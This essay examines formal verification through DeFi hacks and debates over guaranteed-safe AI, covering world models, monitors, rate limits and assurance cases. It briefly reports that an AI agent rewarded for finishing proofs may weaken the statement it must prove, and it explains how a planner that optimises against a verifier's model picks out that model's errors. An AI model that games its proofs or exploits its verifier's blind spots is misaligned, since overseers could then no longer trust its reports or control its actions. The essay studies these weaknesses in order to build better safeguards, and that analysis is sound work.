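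Stolen keys and deception may cost more than faulty code. Bonuccelli's article *Beyond the Audit*, which the security firm Dedaub published in September 2026, examines 135 major hacks since January 2024. Operational failures, such as phishing and stolen keys, caused 44 of them (33%) but accounted for $3.3 billion of the $4.9 billion lost (67%). One hack accounts for about 29% of the total losses, and without it the operational share falls to 53%. In the first eight months of 2026, that share was only 34%. An AI system classified the hacks, and Dedaub sells audits and advice on operational security, so the figures need independent confirmation.

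The samples are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues excluded insiders and attacks that involved anything outside the blockchain, and Chaliasos and colleagues kept only faults in contracts and in the design of services. These criteria excluded most stolen-key cases from both studies. A stolen key counts as a world-model error because a proof that only the owner's key can move the funds remains true after a thief has copied the key.

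### The missing denominator

All of these samples consist of bugs or attacks. Calculating a failure rate for verified contracts would also require counting the ones that never failed, which none of these studies does. For example, if five verified contracts had lost money, the failure rate would be 10% with 50 verified contracts in total, but 0.1% with 5,000.

The closest thing to a denominator comes from a survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, in which 59% of developers and 48% of auditors used at least one tool that can find logic faults. But the survey covered only 49 people, counted people rather than contracts, and included testing tools as well as provers.

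Earlier checks also affect which faults remain for attackers to find. Among the bugs that Zhang and colleagues considered beyond existing tools, accounting errors made up 27% of those from contests but only 9% of those in deployed contracts. Price manipulation made up 6% and 34%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues infer that audits are especially good at catching accounting errors. Proofs could have a similar effect. Even if they removed most faults before launch, losses at verified contracts would still come largely from faults the proofs didn't cover.

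Ethereum's deposit contract is a verified contract with no well-known failure. It receives the ether that people stake and records each deposit in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into one short fingerprint. By 7 October 2026 it had recorded 2,565,727 deposits, according to Baek.

The first team to verify the contract began before its launch in 2020 and found several faults. With a completely full tree, the contract would have returned the fingerprint of an empty one. The team had thought this code was correct until they failed to prove it. The contract also accepted some malformed deposits, whose senders would have lost their ether. Another fault could have blocked every deposit after a future change to Ethereum's fees. The team missed this one until the contract's developers reviewed the specification with them, because they had considered only the current fees. The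 developers fixed all these faults, so none became an incident that a later study could count.

The proofs themselves had gaps. Cassez points out in *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (2021) that the computer-checked part of the first proof did not formally define a Merkle tree. According to Baek, the early bytecode proofs also covered different builds from the one now on Ethereum. Baek has since proved that the deployed bytecode adds exactly the accepted deposits to the tree, in order, provided that the tree was correct to begin with, but has not checked that condition against the live contract's storage. The property that people need has also changed. Since an upgrade in 2025, Ethereum has read new deposits from the contract's log instead of checking them against the tree. Baek proved that a single valid deposit produces the right log entry, but not that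 the log as a whole matches the list of deposits.

The deposit contract is also unusually easy to protect. It takes ether in and never pays any out, so it offers a thief much less than a lending pool does. Other contracts have survived for years without a proof of their deployed code. WETH9, the contract behind wrapped ether, holds about 2.16 million ether and had been running since December 2017, almost nine years before Baek's proof about its bytecode. Perez and Livshits, whose work Chaliasos and colleagues cite, found that attackers had exploited only 1.98% of 23,000 contracts that researchers had reported as vulnerable.

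It would therefore take many verified contracts to establish a low failure rate. If *n* similar contracts fail independently with probability *p*, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If none of 30 contracts fails, the failure rate could still be almost 10%, and it would take about 300 contracts without a failure to lower the limit to 1%.

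To find out whether the proofs made the difference, researchers would also need to compare verified and unverified contracts of similar age, complexity and value. Teams are probably more likely to pay for a proof when a contract will hold a lot of money. That money also attracts attackers, which could make verification look less effective than it is. But the same teams can afford more audits, which could make verification look more effective than it is.

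## Does the DeFi record count against guaranteed-safe AI?

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for verified contracts without knowing how many of them never failed. A critic of guaranteed-safe AI can still argue from the DeFi record by analogy:

1. DeFi is a favourable case for proof, because its programs are short, deterministic and public.
2. Verified DeFi services nevertheless lost money because of events in their surroundings.
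3. Advanced AI systems would act in surroundings that are much harder to model.
4. Guarantees for AI will therefore fail in the same way.

The conclusion is too broad, because DeFi is a favourable case only in some respects and only some of the losses came from outside the code. Still, most settings where people want to use AI do seem harder to model than a blockchain.

### Simple code, hostile users

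DeFi code is easier to verify than most software. Every computer on the network runs a contract the same way, and anyone can check that a proof is about the deployed bytecode, as Baek did for Ethereum's deposit contract.

Anyone can call a DeFi contract, study its code in private and fund an attack with a flash loan. A thief has the proceeds as soon as the transaction ends, and victims seldom get everything back unless the thief returns it. People near a delivery cart in a warehouse, however, try to avoid being hit. A fault that appears in one operation in a billion might do no harm in the warehouse for years, but in DeFi attackers have a reason to look for it.

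The DeFi record is therefore too pessimistic a guide to AI systems that work in controlled settings with few attackers. It is a better guide to the most dangerous systems, because they are also likely to face attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues expect people and other AI systems to try to break safety measures, and give this as a reason why tests are not enough. If nobody trusts the AI system itself, the gatekeeper also has to assume that every plan it checks may come from an attacker.

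### What the proofs left out

Published accounts report some kind of proof for five of the services that lost money in the previous section's table. At Balancer and Euler, the fault was in the service's own code. The other three losses came mainly from events outside the code: the dai price at Compound, the missing bidders at MakerDAO and the token that interrupted a trade on Uniswap.

As far as published accounts show, none of the three proofs modeled what went wrong. MakerDAO's proofs did not include bidders, and Uniswap's analysis did not include token code. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI would have required both, because the world model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification. These losses are strong evidence against leaving the environment out of a proof, but much weaker evidence about proofs that include it.

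However, requiring the model to contain everything relevant does not help a team find out what is relevant. Specialists can also specify the environment incorrectly. One of Babel and colleagues' two models of MakerDAO assumed perfectly efficient auctions, a year after real ones had sold ether for almost nothing. On the other hand, Baek caught a false assumption about Ethereum early because the proofs stated it explicitly.

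### The case from physics and biology

Two critics of guaranteed-safe AI raised similar doubts without relying on DeFi. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) begins with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

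His other main comparison is to self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on them and lives are at stake, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He expects biology to be harder still. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A modeller also needs data about the starting conditions, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Someone modelling the effects of misinformation would not even know whose minds to include, because a user can post a chatbot's answer anywhere.

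In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications. The AI-written proofs about Signal's software fit this view so far, since people still have to review the specifications and processor models.

He also asks how a buyer would know that the DNA synthesiser on the bench is the machine described in the proof. DeFi has an advantage here because the deployed bytecode is public. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect what is running on the server.

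Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains Hypothesis, a library that about a million developers use to test their programs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using formal verification alongside other methods, but thinks that several papers promise too much. He says even a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for the provers he knows, and that treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the problem easier but the conclusions irrelevant. Similarly, the simplified arithmetic in Certora's model of Balancer could have caused a good rule to miss a rounding error.

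Guaranteed-safe AI mostly avoids the problem of network size, because the verifier can check a network's proposed actions and ignore its parameters. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the difficulty, since somebody must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather list the possible threats directly and ask why each one would or would not cause harm. He also doesn't think developers can avoid the difficulty by building only tools that answer questions, because a user could turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that keeps asking it what to do next.

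### The reply to the critics

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, answers both men in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but points out that a model can be true without being exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature is equally correct at 20 and 45, and it may not need complete data about the starting conditions.

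She also rejects the choice between certainty and estimates, because a verifier might prove that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Dickson had said he would find claims about rough failure rates more reasonable, but he added that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never happens. Both have a point, because a 1% bound can be good enough for a cooling system but useless for a DNA synthesiser.

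Ammann responds to the complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods by arguing that short periods may be enough if a simpler backup controller can take over. The verifier then only has to show that the advanced controller stays in states from which the backup can recover. In the earlier warehouse example, the cart is safe if it starts braking while everyone is more than 2.5 metres away. A person and the cart can approach each other at up to 3 metres per second, so if the cart checks its surroundings ten times a second, they can get at most 0.6 metres closer over two check intervals. The advanced controller can therefore stay in charge while everyone is more than 3.1 metres away, and nobody has to predict where the workers will be in an hour.

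This works because the cart can stop. Many DeFi thefts happen within a single transaction, which leaves no time for a backup to take over. At Moonwell, people spotted the wrong price within four minutes, but correcting it took five days. An AI system that trades or sends messages may be more like a smart contract than a cart, because it cannot take back a message that somebody has read.

Her broadest argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed-safe AI at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who proposes testing instead. But some assumptions are much safer than others. A lender that caps its total loans against a token can limit its losses while assuming very little about the token, whereas a proof that auctions will cover the debt holds only if bidders turn up.

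Dalrymple and colleagues go further, arguing that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate world model, so it must be possible to build one. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker can succeed with a narrower model than a verifier needs. The people who robbed Balancer had to understand only one way of trading against the pools, while a verifier would have had to cover every way, in a form that people could audit.

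Both critics had also objected that Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers that demand a proof of safety seemed to require centuries of progress in biology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says he meant something simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. A proof is plausible because this is a property of the machine. But safety would then depend on the board's decisions, much as Aave's depositors depended on the decision to accept rsETH as collateral.

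Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. In his own comment there, he complains that advocates argue the approach is feasible by limiting it to closed, well-understood domains, then argue it is important by citing the risks of near-future AI in general. He calls it "vaporware", though he would welcome a demonstration that proved him wrong. Ammann, however, states the limits openly. She recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains, and considers it unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. Her openness makes her case more credible, but she also concedes much of what the critics say about open environments. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad protection. They may, but the theft at KelpDAO shows that the connections between them would need proofs too.

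### When something looks for the model's mistakes

A team can allow for an imperfect world model by using the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, where ε is the largest probability that the model is wrong at any step. The size of ε depends on who chooses the steps.

Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in 10,000, and that in each such case it predicts a wonderful result. A system that picks its plans at random gets through five steps without meeting an error with probability 0.9999⁵, or 99.95%. Another system considers 10,000 random plans at each step and takes the one with the best predicted result. The probability that these include at least one of the model's mistakes is

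1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Whenever the plans include a mistake, the system picks one, because it looks best. So ε, the probability of an error at each step, is 0.63, and the probability of five steps without an error is 0.37⁵, or less than 1%. A better planner that considers 50,000 plans at each step raises ε above 0.99.

The formula is still correct, but a team that tested the model on random plans would have estimated ε at 0.0001. An attacker who knows one of the model's mistakes and can trigger it raises ε to 1, and the bound falls to zero. Balancer's attackers did something similar by exploiting a rounding error that was negligible in ordinary trades.

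The bound holds against an attacker only if ε limits the error under every strategy the attacker could use. Records of ordinary operation cannot establish that, however long they are. A sound overapproximation avoids the problem because it includes everything the real system can do, leaving no omissions for an attacker to find. Whether guarantees can work in hostile environments therefore depends largely on whether overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful.

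### Loose enough to be true, tight enough to be useful

For the warehouse cart's model to cover the worker on a scooter, who moves at 6 metres per second, the cart must brake whenever anyone comes within 6.5 metres, so it will hardly be able to move down a busy aisle. At half its speed, the cart stops in half a second, after travelling about 13 centimetres, so it needs to brake only when someone comes within 3.1 metres. The operator can accept a slower cart or ban scooters.

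Lenders face the same kind of choice. Deng and colleagues' formula for the largest tolerable price error *δ* can be turned round to give the largest safe collateral factor *f*:

*f* = (1 − *δ*) / (1 + *δ*).

A lender that wanted to withstand the 42.5% price change observed on Uniswap could lend at most 40% of the collateral's reported value, compared with 70% at a typical service. Fewer people would borrow, but the service could still operate. A lender that relied on this limit alone to withstand Bonzo's trillionfold price error could lend only one dollar against a trillion dollars of reported collateral, so it needs other defences against errors of that size.

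Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that we can learn anything useful from sound overapproximations. The examples of the slow cart and the cautious lender suggest that this is too strong, at least for small systems with measurable limits. His objection is stronger for MakerDAO's auctions, because a model that lets bidders do anything can't be used to distinguish a good auction design from a bad one.

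One of Ammann's own examples shows how a model can be too permissive and too strict at once. To rule out that a virus can infect people, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. But Dickson notes that a DNA sequence can do harm without encoding a virus, so a synthesiser with this check might still make something dangerous.

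### A helicopter that withstood its attackers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against professional hackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter made by Boeing. In 2013, the hackers compromised the standard version so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to Klein and colleagues' *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018).

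Engineers then rebuilt the software on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. Computer-checked proofs show that no program running on seL4 can change another's data or gain new permissions unless the system's policy allows it. The engineers put the camera software and other unverified programs in a separate compartment. Commands from the ground could reach the flight computer only through a small component that checked whether they were genuine.

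The hackers could read the source code and design documents, as attackers in DeFi usually can. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they spent six weeks attacking the new version without success. They were then given control of the camera compartment but could not break out of it. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the test in flight with people on board. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick took over some subsystems but could not affect the flight. DARPA (2025) wrote that nobody had hacked the system.

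HACMS is good evidence that skilled attackers do not always find a way round a proof. The engineers chose a property that depended on boundaries inside the computer, which they controlled, so they did not need to model the weather or the enemy. Klein and colleagues report that the team fitted the technology to an existing helicopter and that Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work. Starting afresh does seem to help with the verified components themselves. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists developing code and proofs together, instead of verifying existing code, among the reasons why verified software had become practical.

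The guarantee was narrower than some later descriptions of it suggest. Klein and colleagues write that much of the software on the vehicles was unverified and that their tools did not yet give an overall proof of security. They assumed strong cryptography and left out radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider harmless-looking commands that can make a drone fail. So Ammann overstates the result when she credits the programme with showing that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. Six weeks of testing by one team of hackers is also a milder test than DeFi's years of exposure to anyone trying to steal $100 million.

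HACMS and the DeFi losses are fairly consistent with each other. A proof can hold against attackers when the designers control everything the property depends on, and it is fragile when the property depends on prices, bidders or other people's servers. An AI system might have guarantees of both kinds. For example, its designers might prove that it can reach the internet only through a filter, which is a claim about boundaries inside a computer, like the one at HACMS. If they also claim that the filter lets nothing harmful through, they are making a claim about the world, and the DeFi record is a reasonable warning about such claims.

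### Theorems about what no verifier can do

Several recent papers prove that verifying general AI systems is impossible in some sense. These results concern the limits of computation and would hold even with a perfect world model, so they neither explain the DeFi losses nor follow from them.

Most of them build on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a gatekeeper that approves programs written by an AI system. Consider a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. If the gatekeeper's rules certify the program, it is unsafe and the rules are wrong. If they don't, it searches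 forever and does no harm, so the rules have missed a safe program.

This argument applies only to programs that can run without limit. Ethereum gives every transaction a limited budget of computation, called gas, so a checker can always find the answer by running the program until the budget is gone. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster than this. The worst case seems to be rare unless someone deliberately writes a program to cause it. He generated 2.2 million random programs, and among those he could classify, a 128-step test caught every unsafe one. But when he wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, only the checker that used its whole budget classified them correctly.

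A gatekeeper also doesn't have to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows that it can work if some checkable set of programs includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. A power grid operator, for example, might lose little by rejecting every plan that doesn't follow one simple format.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under strict definitions of these terms. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume is safe, and a generally intelligent system can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They construct a program that runs forever if the system declares that the program will stop. Anyone who trusts the system can work out that the program stops, but the system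 would be wrong if it said so. A system that declined to answer such questions might still be extremely capable, but it would not be generally intelligent under this definition. Panigrahy and Sharan note that looser definitions of the three terms may be compatible.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property of a self-modifying system will survive its next change. The proof assumes that the system can compute anything computable and modify itself without restriction. He grants that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, although the computation may be impractically long. The theorem is a serious obstacle to certifying a self-improving system once and for all. A gatekeeper could still demand a proof for each new version and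 refuse any version without one, but some safe improvements would then never be used.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from proven parts that always finish their computation. Rice's theorem rules out a method that can verify alignment for every possible system, but not for systems built this way. The paper also describes a filter that tests each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. The guarantee assumes that someone has already written a correct test, which the paper calls the judge function. A lending contract that values collateral at the reported price is a filter of this kind. It always finishes and applies its test correctly, but if the reported price is wrong, it can still approve a $9 million loan against a few dollars' worth of SAUCE.

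## What a verification claim can honestly promise

A contract that lends $9 million against a few dollars' worth of tokens may still have a correct proof. Whether depositors are misled depends on how the team describes that proof. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification, but writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that the phrase alone gives him little confidence in a system.

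Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that no proof checker can determine whether the model accurately represents the program or whether the specification describes what people want. Readers can judge both themselves, but only if the claim includes enough detail.

### What a complete claim contains

The lending contract from the earlier example allows loans of up to 75% of the collateral's reported value. Its developers could call it "verified safe", or they could publish this:

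| Part of the claim | The lending contract |
|---|---|
| Property | Immediately after any loan, the borrower's debt is at most 75% of the collateral's value at the price the oracle reports. |
| Exact version | The bytecode at a stated Ethereum address, with its fingerprint and its settings on a stated date. |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | Tokens arrive in full when users transfer them, and balances never change on their own. |
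| Trusted base | The prover, its solver and the model of Ethereum's instructions. |
| Simplified or left out | The price at which the collateral would sell, interest, later price changes, liquidations, and whether depositors can withdraw. |
| What would make the claim lapse | A change to the code or settings, a new kind of collateral, or an Ethereum upgrade that alters how an instruction works. |

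Few depositors will read a table like this, but a short summary can still be accurate: "No loan can take a borrower's debt above 75% of the collateral's reported value. We have not shown that the collateral would sell for that much." The second sentence describes the risk that cost depositors $250 in the example.

If the team made the stronger claim that selling the collateral right after a loan would cover the debt, that claim would not hold whenever the market was too thin for the tokens to sell for three quarters of the reported price.

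The version matters because a model can pass every check without describing the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that runs on several computers at once. The model Claude returned had little to do with Etcd's code and was essentially the one in the appendix of a well-known paper on the underlying method.

A team should also settle the specification before AI starts on the proof. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. In their work on Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues guarded against this by accepting a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against an already approved specification.

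Publishing one example that satisfies all the assumptions also helps, because it shows that they don't contradict each other. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI tool that had to formalise the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 5 × 9 = 45). The tool declared *x* to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false statement became provable. For the lending contract, one ordinary loan that meets every assumption would show that the assumptions are consistent.

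Finally, a claim can have an expiry date. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a suggestion from the 2024 framework that developers deploy an AI system for a limited period. The system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone had verified it again by the end of that period.

### seL4's list of assumptions

*What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually frank account of what the proofs take for granted about seL4, the kernel that protected DARPA's helicopter. It lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof leaves out. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, such as network cards, must be absent or behave properly. In the part of the proof about how the kernel itself uses memory, people had to work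 out the necessary conditions by hand, and the developers tell readers that "you have to trust us" to have found them all.

The proof that secrets cannot leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could travel. The developers say this assumption is false. The model leaves out timing, for example, so an attacker may still learn something from how long an operation takes. The developers therefore claim confidentiality only for the channels in the model.

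They also write that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", which is a little generous. The guarantee doesn't cover someone whose network card has an unverified driver with direct access to memory, although the list of assumptions lets that person find this out.

The claim "seL4 is verified" is incomplete without the configuration, because choosing a different processor brings different files into the build. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on seL4's forum, explains that the build combines all the C code for one configuration into a single file. The proof fails if any function that the kernel calls has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proofs, adds that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't capture.

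### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. They started from the tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test is a small program that passes its input to some of a library's functions.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems show that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker comparable to Lean, confirmed them.

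The guarantee covers only a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that the model leaves out multithreading, libraries loaded at run time, and misbehaving hardware. The theorems don't cover functions the tests never call. A calendar library that always returned the wrong day would pass if it didn't crash and the test contained no assertion about the day.

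Most people run machine code other than the RISC-V version. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V ones and harder to model. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different instructions, which the RISC-V proof does not cover. This limit may not last, since Leip announced what his team believes is the first published proof of this kind about a complete Linux process on x86.

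Patches can also make the verified code differ from the code people run. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the work. If the proof covers the repaired code, it doesn't apply to copies installed before those fixes.

Anthropic's one-line summary, that Claude "formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries", is accurate but doesn't indicate how much of each library the proofs cover. The introduction to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is less precise. It calls for ways to prove that code is "free of bugs" and suggests that formal verification could provide this guarantee, but the theorems exclude only certain failures. The full headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) ends with "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries", which a reader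 could easily take to mean all the code in them. EconoTimes' headline, which mentions 239 entry points, is plainer and closer to the theorem.

### lean-zip and SP1

The publicity for lean-zip went further beyond the theorem by using the phrase "end to end". An accurate claim would be that the decompressor restores exactly what the compressor received, for any data under a gigabyte, provided that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) comes close by limiting the guarantee to "every input covered by its assumptions".

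People may assume too much even from the accurate version. The theorem would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, in which case the "compressed" file would be no smaller.

A team can also list its assumptions and still be wrong about what it has proved. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so other people don't have to rerun it. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and Nethermind had verified the correctness of 62 machine instructions in SP1. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, an article on an Ethereum Foundation website, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

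Three of the remaining instructions had no theorem, and six had unfinished proofs. For four of those six, the team had also used the wrong specification, comparing loads of two or four bytes with the rule for loading one. Another theorem had contradictory assumptions because of a copying mistake, so it proved nothing.

The theorem for the last instruction, a kind of jump, was valid, but its assumptions excluded some legitimate programs. Standard tests showed that SP1 crashed on those programs. Gunton accepts that this bug was outside the project's scope. The team had set out to prove that SP1 never accepts a wrong result, and had not tried to prove that it can handle every valid program. But the announcement used the word "correctness", which suggests both.

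Succinct fixed the bug in its next release. Gunton acknowledges that the announcement was open about many of its assumptions, but considers parts of it seriously misleading. The published proofs didn't specify which version of SP1 they described. He recommends stating the versions, rebuilding the proofs after every relevant change, and proving a few theorems about the whole system, which are easier to interpret than dozens of small ones.

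### Watching the assumptions in operation

An accurate claim is of little use if nobody notices when it stops holding. A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. In the "simplex" design, the system responds to a mismatch by switching from the advanced controller to a simple backup, like the one that stops the warehouse cart. Safety then depends on the backup, the monitor and the switch between controllers, so the advanced controller can remain a black box.

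Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody has proved how large its error can get. Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when the real ball moves differently from the simulated one and hand control to a backup.

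This works under three conditions:

- The monitor can observe the deviation.
- There is time to act, which means that detection, switching and recovery together take less time than the harm does.
- The system has a safe state that the backup can reach.

Suppose the warehouse cart's model assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres per second, and a monitor measures their speed ten times a second. A worker on a scooter approaches at 6 metres per second while the cart moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. The monitor needs two sightings to calculate a speed, so up to 0.2 seconds may pass before it reacts. The gap shrinks by 1.4 metres in that time and by another 6.5 metres while the cart stops. The cart is therefore sure to stop in time only if the scooter comes into view more than 7.9 metres away. If the scooter comes round a corner 4 metres away, the monitor will detect that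 it is moving faster than the model assumes, but too late for the cart to stop in time.

A stopped cart is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to be able to fly and land it.

### Monitors in DeFi

The lending contract's stronger claim depends on the sale price of the collateral, and a monitor can partly observe this. Suppose the only market is an automated exchange that holds *R* of the tokens, keeps the product of its reserves constant and charges no fee. Someone who sells *q* tokens there receives, on average, this fraction of the starting price for each:

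*R* / (*R* + *q*).

The fraction is at least 0.75 as long as *q* ≤ *R*/3. If the oracle reports the exchange's price correctly, the monitor can add up borrowers' deposited collateral and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a third of the exchange's reserve. But the people who supplied that reserve can withdraw it at any time, so the alarm may sound only after the reserve is gone.

Other deviations are harder to see. At KelpDAO, the corrupted servers sent false data to the verifier and correct data to the monitoring tools.

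Time is usually the bigger problem, because a monitor that reads completed transactions cannot stop a theft that takes only one transaction. A check inside the contract can cancel the transaction before it completes. Balancer's pools could have recalculated the value of a share after every swap, with enough precision, and cancelled any swap that lowered it. But somebody would have had to think of that rule, and every trader would have paid for the extra computation.

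The attackers drained many Balancer pools, so a quick response to the first thefts could still have saved money in the others. Pausing helped with the newest pools, but the power to pause a pool expired after a set period, which had already passed for many older ones. Those pools had no backup to switch to, however good the alarm. Trail of Bits notes that what people can do in an emergency depends on whether they can pause or upgrade the system.

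Letting such a power expire is reasonable because whoever holds it, or steals its key, can freeze other people's money. A complete claim about the pools would have included the date the protection ended.

A paused contract is not always in a safe state. If a lender suspends all activity while prices are falling, nobody can liquidate loans and its losses may grow.

### Limits on exposure

A limit on exposure applies to every transaction, so unlike a monitor, it doesn't depend on detecting that something is wrong. Trail of Bits recommends such controls, including limits on how fast money can leave, because they also reduce the damage from kinds of attack that nobody has recognised yet.

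Suppose a pool holds $100 million and its contract lets at most $2 million leave in any 60 minutes. If the developers can stop a theft within 50 minutes, which is how long Bonzo took to pause lending, the thief gets at most $2 million. If they need five days, as Moonwell did to correct its price, the thief could empty the pool, because the limit would allow $240 million to leave in that time. A rate limit therefore has to be set according to how quickly the developers can respond.

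The earlier $20 million cap on a token used as collateral limits losses only if the oracle's price for that token is correct. Bonzo's attacker needed only a few dollars' worth of SAUCE, well below any such cap. A cap on the number of tokens the pool lends against SAUCE would have limited the loss, because a contract can count the tokens it lends without consulting an oracle. The cap has to apply to all borrowers together, since one person can open many accounts.

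Rate limits can also hurt honest users. In a panic, depositors have to wait to withdraw because of the hourly limit, and someone with a large balance could use up the limit to keep others from withdrawing.

The operator of an AI agent can likewise cap its spending at $500 a day without predicting what it will buy. Other harms have no obvious unit to count. Limiting how many messages the agent sends, for example, doesn't prevent it from leaking a password, because one message is enough.

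### Assurance cases

None of these measures shows a depositor how safe the whole service is. Engineers in fields such as aviation, railways and nuclear power combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. They divide the overall claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. A proof can support some of these claims, while others need tests, operating records or expert opinion.

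Suppose the lending team proves that the collateral will cover every new loan for the next year if four assumptions hold. It estimates the chance that each will fail at some point in the year:

- 2% for the sale price
- 1% for the oracle
- 0.1% for the behaviour of the tokens
- 0.1% for the trusted base

The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum, 3.2%, whether or not the failures are independent. Making the trusted base ten times more reliable would lower this bound only to 3.11%. Halving the risk in the sale price would lower it to 2.2%, so the team should probably reduce that risk first.

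Evidence for an assumption can be strong. In the same project as the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The proof can't establish that the description matches the Python people use, so this remains an assumption. OpenNET reports a comparison with CPython, the standard implementation, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. That rate may not hold for programs chosen by an attacker, which would not be random.

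The main objection to assurance cases is that confidence in the whole case rests on judgement. Someone chose the 2% in the example without measuring it, perhaps after looking at a few calm years, and the sum leaves out any assumption the team forgot to list. The people who write the case also tend to want the system approved. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave reported on the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people. He found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long.

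Defenders can reply, much as Ammann does for guaranteed-safe AI, that people make these judgements anyway, and that writing them down exposes them to review. A reader can dispute the 2% or point out a missing assumption. Haddon-Cave could trace the errors in the Nimrod safety case because they were on paper, but he did so only after the crew had died.

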